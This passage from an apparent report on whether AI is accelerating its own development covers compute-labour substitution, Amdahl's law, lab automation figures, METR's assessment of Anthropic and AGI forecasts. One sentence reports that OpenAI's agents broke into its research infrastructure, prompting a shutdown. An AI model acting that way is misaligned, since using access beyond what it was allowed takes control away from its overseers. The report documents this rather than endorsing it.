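If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for the shortage of chips, and the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is 1, λ × (1 − γ) has to exceed β, which is harder to satisfy. If σ is below 1, research effort cannot grow past a fixed limit, and a software explosion is possible only if β is below 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

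A ceiling can still be high. With σ at 0.5 and a weight of only 0.1 on compute, adding labour can raise research effort up to tenfold. The same limit applies to Thorstad's algorithm, in which a tenth of the work cannot be sped up.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to changing prices, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The size of that response gives σ. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies use 2% more of it per employee, σ is 2.

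The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A second estimate, which counts experiments near the size of the largest current models instead of raw computing power, is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

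The two estimates disagree because one uses the price of a calculation, which fell, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because models grew so fast. In both, companies spent a smaller share of their research money on people. If computing was getting cheaper, that looks like a willing switch to a substitute, but if it was getting more expensive, computing looks like something companies couldn't do without.

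Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute at most companies, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Their staff numbers include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job postings and sites where employees report their pay.

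The baseline also has problems. Adding the size of the companies' largest models to the calculation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the baseline described the companies correctly. Whitfill and Wu say that their results stay qualitatively similar across several checks, but this isn't quite true for the baseline. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, with so much uncertainty that it could easily be below 1. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers σ to 0.89, which makes the two inputs complements and implies a ceiling rather than a possible explosion.

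Eth and Davidson had anticipated the bottleneck. They replied that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need, so automated researchers could run ever more of them on the same chips. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient. If companies use that gain to build better models, an experiment near the new frontier takes up as large a share of their chips as before. Eth and Davidson's reply holds for experiments on models of a fixed ability, but not if researchers must test each idea on something close to the best current system.

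Training time raises a similar difficulty. If each generation of AI takes months to train, generations cannot follow one another in days. Better algorithms would help, as Eth and Davidson again expect. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good system in half the time or a better one in the same time. But an explosion needs systems that are both better and faster to train, so each gain has to be divided between the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other inputs that could run short, including data, chips to run the AI researchers, and human labour for any part of the work that AI cannot do.

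Much therefore depends on how far researchers can trust small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion, because it raises the number of experiments only once. It would change them if automated researchers kept getting better at predicting from small tests, so that each generation learned more than the last from the same chips. We can't learn whether they would from past spending, because people did nearly all the research in those years. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ directly, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress.

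## What AI laboratories have measured so far

Good's loop requires better AI to speed up AI research, and the faster research to produce better AI sooner than people would have without it. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on the first requirement, mostly about how much research work they hand to their own models. The second is harder to observe. The best evidence on it comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data for the assessment. According to AP (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

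### How much of the work machines do

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched a coding agent, which can write and run code by itself. Merged lines per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because lines measure the quantity of code and not its quality.

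The two figures together are consistent with people writing as much code as before, because Claude's share can reach 80% by adding a lot of new code. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, and Claude writes 80% of them, the other 160 lines are still more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. Some of those 160 lines come from other automatic tools or from untracked use of Claude, and one employee reported having written no code for about five months. The code Claude has added includes over 800 fixes it made in April to a class of errors. The supervising engineer thought these would have taken a person four years, but nobody was going to spend that long on them, so the fixes were a real benefit but did not save four years of labour.

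Anthropic published a broader measure in September, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as a prototype built from Anthropic's internal work records, including Slack messages. The index rates research tasks on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, ranging from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At the fifth, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

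The share rose very fast, but it cannot grow 26-fold again because it cannot exceed 100%. It also does not measure the pace of the work, since a laboratory could let AI lead every task and still take just as long to finish each one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the human total. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent can spend an hour on something that a person would have done in five minutes or known not to try.

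OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

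OpenAI's researchers posted fewer and fewer requests for help in a main internal support channel, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because attendance had fallen. OpenAI knows of no other human support channel that took over the questions, so the researchers presumably found help elsewhere. The decline in requests looks less impressive than some of OpenAI's other figures, but it may be among the more reliable ones because no one had to estimate their own productivity to produce it.

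### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives every new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Speeding up AI training is the kind of work Good had in mind, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. Engineers have already spent years on the code that trains Claude, so it has much less inefficiency left to remove.

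In another experiment, which was closer to research, Anthropic had a group of agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and a combined 800 hours of work. That is roughly ten times the hours two people work in a week, but the agents could work in parallel. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

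Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher took an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April. But the models won only about 20% of comparisons at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice. At those rates, a model would win most comparisons overall only if more than two-thirds of researchers' decisions were as poor as those in the first set.

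METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic reports about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. Those three models do not show this acceleration, since the horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second, but three data points are too few to establish a slowdown.

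The measure is now reaching its limit. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks. A system with a twelve-hour horizon fails half of the twelve-hour tasks, so a project that needed five of them in a row to succeed, with nobody checking the results, would succeed about 3% of the time. The horizon would rise in the same way whether people or machines did the research behind each new model, so it is evidence about the loop only when combined with evidence about who did that research.

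### Why automation can rise while progress does not

Suppose that a project takes ten months, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Eight months shrink to 0.8, the other two stay as they were, and the project takes 2.8 months. It is about 3.6 times faster, not ten times. In general, if a share s of the time becomes k times faster, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, the rule that also limits Thorstad's partly accelerated algorithm.

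| Share of the time that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once most of the work is automated, automating a few more percentage points of it matters more than making the AI faster. In the example, the two months of human work were 20% of the original project but are 71% of the new one, so the staff would feel busier with the parts that AI cannot do.

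The project might also not speed up at all. Suppose its experiments need ten months on the company's chips, running alongside the staff's work. The staff now finish in 2.8 months but have to wait for the chips, so the project still takes ten months even though AI does most of the work. The pace of progress would also stay the same if ideas became harder to find as quickly as the work became faster, as in the returns model.

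Both companies have met early forms of this problem. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI expects its overall pace to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, and thinks chips may become a more important limit. Its experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its stock of chips had also grown considerably, so agents cannot account for the whole increase. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents that employees work with directly were working six hours for every hour of human work. Even outside the technical teams, reading everything their agents wrote would take employees half the working week. In response, employees built tools to keep track of the agents, so part of the time they saved went into supervision.

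Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work took half of the time, output could at most double, even if coding took no time. Since output rose eightfold, the amount of other work per piece of code must have fallen. Staff must be writing code that they once would have thought not worth the effort, such as quick trials of ideas that mostly fail. This code has some value, but less per line than the code they wrote in 2024. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

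### What the staff think

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower estimate. It puts the benefit at about 1.55 times, as if every employee had worked 55% faster, and at about 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It calls this a low-confidence guess, but adds that Anthropic employees who have thought about the matter in some detail probably believe something closer to 1.5 than to 4. In May, METR (2026) made a similar criticism of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report.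 METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. These estimates came from informal Slack polls and interviews. Even if they were accurate, the company's overall progress may have sped up much less. By Amdahl's law, doing 55% of the work 12 times as fast only doubles the overall pace.

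### Whether the models are improving faster

To find out whether new models are more capable than they otherwise would be, researchers need a scale that can still measure models as they improve. A single benchmark, or standard test, stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 37 of them by May 2026. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, explains that the index uses item response theory, a method that places models and tests on one scale and can score a model that has taken only some of the tests.

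In the basic form of the theory, a model of ability C facing a test of difficulty D has a chance of success of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose that ten points triple the odds. A model that starts at 50% goes to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. Its gains on that test get smaller although its ability is rising steadily, and a harder test would show the rise continuing.

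A straight line on this index is already exponential growth in the odds, much like a steady gain in chess rating. In an intelligence explosion, the line would keep getting steeper. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports Epoch's view that a faster trend began in early 2024, when AI still wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. Progress can therefore speed up without Good's loop, so a steeper line alone does not show that the loop has started. Writing in May, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

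METR's assessment in November went further, drawing on work with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October that included access to internal test scores, data on training and computing, and about 15 interviews. thezvi quotes its conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged the pace to be about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

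The result depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. Thezvi concedes that, with released models alone, a reader could still see one jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate. He argues that the newer internal models, three of which Anthropic had finished training between July and October, rule this out. Including them strengthens the case but makes the calculation difficult for outsiders to repeat.

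METR named two reasons it might have overestimated the change, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The index uses easily checked tasks, on which models may improve faster than they do in general, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The first reason matters more for the comparison with Good. A machine learns easily checked tasks well because training can reward right answers, but training has no such signal for deciding which research problem deserves a year of work. METR confined its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", a limit that AP's phrase about developing AI twice as quickly leaves out.

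METR was confident that the computing power used in training had not begun to grow faster and so could not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR that the benefit came mostly from AI assistance and much less from AI working alone, so this is the first step of Good's loop, but with people still involved. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

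### Whether AI alone has doubled the pace

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. AI must cause the doubling, so a doubling of the total pace is not enough. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old one, and AI would be multiplying that by about 1.6. By this calculation, AI would double the pace only if the total reached about 2.7 times the old pace, near the top of METR's interval. There are other ways to divide the credit, and METR considered its interviews and surveys consistent with AI causing a full doubling.

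Anthropic's official estimate of the speed-up from AI changed several times in a few months. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version, which gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In September, according to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with that model.

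METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the doubling threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

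Zinner is right that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But they also show that a threshold with a specific date describes this kind of change poorly. Anthropic had the data, a numerical definition and good reason to get the answer right, and still could not name the month in which the pace doubled. Vinge expected a soft takeoff to cause such arguments over when it had begun.

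### Whether the speed-up will continue

We can't tell from one doubling of the pace of research whether the loop can sustain itself, because better tools can speed up research permanently without causing any further acceleration. In the returns model, too, the explosive and fading cases look much the same at first.

METR looked for anything that might prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, including a lack of data, a shortage of chips for training or experiments, and limits to improving algorithms. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck and concluded that there was a significant risk of still faster progress. Thezvi takes this to mean that there is no clear bottleneck, and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR was more cautious because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied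 more detail. It was not confident in its assessment and thought it might be missing something important.

Readers cannot check METR's reasoning here, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish defended the removal by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up too. That motive is reasonable, but the removal means that the most important published finding about the loop rests on trust in METR. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that it may therefore be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

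OpenAI's figures suggest that the pace depends on people's decisions as well as on the machines. In July, after its agents broke into its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning, or training by reward, fell sharply. In August it restricted work on Astra, its newest class of model, because of the model's possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the loss. The company could slow one line of research within days, but the total amount of training it analysed hardly changed.

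## Predicted dates and the pace of the wider economy

Under the technological-event framing, the singularity has a threshold that can be dated at least roughly. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all gave dates, and enough years have passed to check several of them. The fair test of each date is its author's own description of what would happen, because people often discuss different events as if they were one. For example, a machine that replaces programmers and a machine that outdoes every human at everything could arrive decades apart.

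### How the early dates have fared

| Prediction | What had to happen | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962: in 1978 | Machines design better machines, and science advances faster than any science ever has | Failed |
| Good, 1965: probably before 2001 | Someone builds a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: within thirty years | The technological means to create superhuman intelligence exist | Expired in 2023, hard to score |
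| Vinge, 1993: between 2005 and 2030 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999: by 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | Depends on the rules |
| Kurzweil, 2005: in 2045 | Computing capacity far beyond that of all human brains brings a profound change | Open |

Good's 1978 guess failed completely, as did the predictions he attached to it, including giant strides in medicine every month and unemployment caused by robots that the main machines had designed. His 1965 forecast is harder to fault, because he said only that the machine was more likely than not to be built.

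Vinge's paper contains two deadlines. Vinge writes in the body that he would be surprised if the event came after 2030, which leaves four years. The abstract's deadline is thirty years from a symposium at the end of March 1993, so it passed about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 was not a superhuman intelligence, but Vinge had predicted only the "technological means" to create one. That prediction was wrong unless later systems built in much the same way become superhuman, in which case somebody could say that the means existed in 2023.

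Vinge also listed symptoms that should appear as the singularity approached. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, and "true technological unemployment" would finally arrive. The automation has clearly begun, since AI now writes much of the code in new software. There is less sign of the unemployment. In the United States, employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen, and economists disagree about how much of the lag AI explains.

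Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and whether one already has depends on the rules. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave judges five minutes to chat with a person and a machine at once. When GPT-4.5 had been told to play a persona, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil agreed to much harder rules in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029. Three judges must each interview one machine and three people, for two hours apiece. The prediction is still open under those rules.

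Nobody can score 2045 yet, and Kurzweil's changed description of the event will make that harder.

### What a missed date shows

Good's argument that better designers make better machines doesn't imply a date. He got 1978 from a guess about how soon engineers could build something like a brain, so the failed prediction counts mainly against that guess and a little against the hypothesis. Suppose someone in 1965 thought there was a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion was possible, and a 60% chance that it would come before 2001 if it was. When the century ended without one, they should have lowered the 50% to about 29%. If they had been 95% sure of the date instead, they should have lowered it to about 5%, because a missed date is stronger evidence against the hypothesis for someone who was surer of the date.

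AI forecasts can also underestimate the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most groups had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political events, did worst, along with the general public. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months mostly took between six and 18 months.

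Surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions AI experts and superforecasters, also suggest that experts underestimate the pace of AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Given recent results, the institute thinks these forecasts are substantially too low. In a later survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

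However, this record covers only eighteen months. Forecasters who underestimate how much test scores will rise in the next year may still predict the singularity too early.

### A forecast that moved three times

The best-known recent date comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that runs from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 had been their most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ when a forecast has a long tail, because 2027 can be more likely than any other single year while more than half of the probability falls after it.

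Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measures they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The group behind the scenario also kept revising its dates. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

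By August the AI Futures Project preferred a method based on coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at that time, a doubling of uplift minus one every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the date in the spring of 2028.

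| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |

The top row uses what Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound. The bottom row uses Anthropic's staff survey at face value, along with the doubling time the group derives from those surveys. Nobody had directly measured the uplift across an AI company, so the forecast varied by three years depending on how much one trusted employees' estimates of their own uplift.

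Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a big revision to their forecasts on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they say a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

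The group calculates from METR's figures that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They were right to change their minds after such a surprise, though they still could not say why the old model had failed. At the low end of METR's range, however, the factor would be only about 1.2 if AI accounted for the same share of the increase. Most of the simpler extrapolations in the update give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while the full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

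In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks people are revising their forecasts in the right direction, but that they are mostly correcting for not having believed what the companies told them earlier.

### What the forecasters are dating

The dates from expert surveys are decades later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. The latest AI Impacts survey asked researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

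| Forecast | What it dates | Central estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lose its human software engineers | 2028 and 2030 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100 |
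| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | None stated |
| AI Impacts, same survey | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 | None stated |

The two AI Impacts dates are the best evidence that wording matters. AI Impacts defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet researchers in the same survey gave a date for occupations 56 years later than their date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. People may think of isolated tasks when asked about tasks, and of whole jobs, such as surgeon or judge, when asked about occupations.

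The answers in that survey were also nearly two years old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Even so, the median date for machines that can do every task has moved much earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

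The institute's date of 2050 is also easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. On that assumption, experts put 50% of the probability before 2050 and 75% before 2065. An even chance without the assumption corresponds to 62.5% of that conditional probability (50% divided by 80%), which simple interpolation puts in about 2057. The experts were also forecasting when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as when it exists. A similar problem had already come up when a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to a figure that looked like a 23% probability of rapid progress by 2030. Experts had in fact forecast what share of the panel would later say that events most resembled that scenario, and the institute corrected its wording.

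Metaculus, a public forecasting site, distinguishes a weak version of general AI from a strong one. Software alone could meet the weak version, whose tests include exam questions and a video game. The strong version also requires a robot to assemble a model car from written instructions, so forecasters reasonably expect it later.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll in which Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, yet 52.4% of the whole sample thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and its members seem to have had different ideas of what AGI is.

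Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI would have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of unsolved questions in mathematics. A quarter of them put it at about 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, even though they presumably agreed on what would count as a solution.

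There is also a dispute about whether forecasts should extrapolate from benchmark tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these tasks with records of the work that AI companies give their own agents. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible assignments, he finds that agents can manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

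A hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings. If the horizon for real work doubled every four months, as the benchmark horizon has, the gap would delay a forecast by a little over two years. Naam's stronger argument is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than this between June and October. But that covers only a few months at one company, and staff may give agents harder and vaguer work as they come to trust them, which would hold the success rate down even as the agents improved.

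### From invention to ordinary use

All these dates are for machines, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that even an accurate date for a capable machine would be little help in predicting when society will change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish the invention of AI methods, the building of useful applications, and the diffusion of those applications through firms, governments and households, each of which moves at its own speed. A laboratory can train a better model in months. Turning it into a product that reads medical scans takes longer, because somebody has to test it on real patients and decide who is liable for its mistakes. Hospitals then have to buy it, retrain staff and change who checks what.

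*Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, an essay by the design company IDEO on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, explains that a technology is adopted when people use it, not when it becomes available, and that diffusion takes decades. Its example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first generating station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. To gain much from them, factory owners had to redesign the building, the flow of work and the training of staff, and they learned how by long trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor do not use "normal" to belittle AI, since they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything.

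Some of the essay has aged badly, such as its remark that the big companies were struggling to produce more advanced models. The argument about diffusion doesn't depend on that remark, since factories would still have had to be redesigned even with a better motor.

The strongest reply to the historical comparison is that AI might help firms adopt it, which electric motors could not do. An AI agent arrives over the internet, runs on computers the firm already has, and can use the same documents and screens as the staff. It can write the software that connects it to an old database, then teach people how to use the result. A new company can also organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from firms that are slow to change.

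Sales of coding tools support the reply. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's coding agent reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release, and the company's total revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. No factory owner could have bought electric motors that fast. But programmers are close to ideal customers because they work on computers, can often tell within minutes whether the output runs, and need little permission to try new tools. Outside programming, even Altman still copied and pasted his email by hand. Better software helps less when the delay comes from laws, clinical trials or public opposition.

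Figures for firms in general have been much less dramatic. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in the autumn of 2023, and just under 10% in August 2025. The share more than doubled in two years, which is fast for a business technology, but a firm that uses a chatbot for its invoices counts the same as one that has reorganized its whole business around AI. The Bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, which raises the count, so newer figures are not comparable with these.

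Software also shows a lag between doing more work and producing more of what people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised releases of finished software. The computer architect Fred Brooks explained half a century ago why the two need not rise together. In IDEO's summary, two programmers in a garage can write a program that does one job, but turning it into a product that strangers can rely on, or fitting it into a larger system, takes many times more work because it requires testing, maintenance and agreement among many people. AI has reduced the work of writing code more than it has reduced the work of these other tasks.

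### Why the slow tasks matter most

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended this reasoning to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat output as a combination of many tasks, some done by machines and others by people. If the tasks are complements, as machines make some of them very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever is still expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. For example, farming became much more productive, and rich countries now spend a small part of their income on food and a large part on health care and education.

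Total output grows at roughly the average of the growth rates of different tasks, weighted by their shares of spending. So a fast-growing task contributes less to total growth if its share shrinks. In the example below, machines do tasks that account for 20% of spending, and output in those tasks grows 40% a year. Output in everything else grows 1% a year. The cases differ only in the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task.

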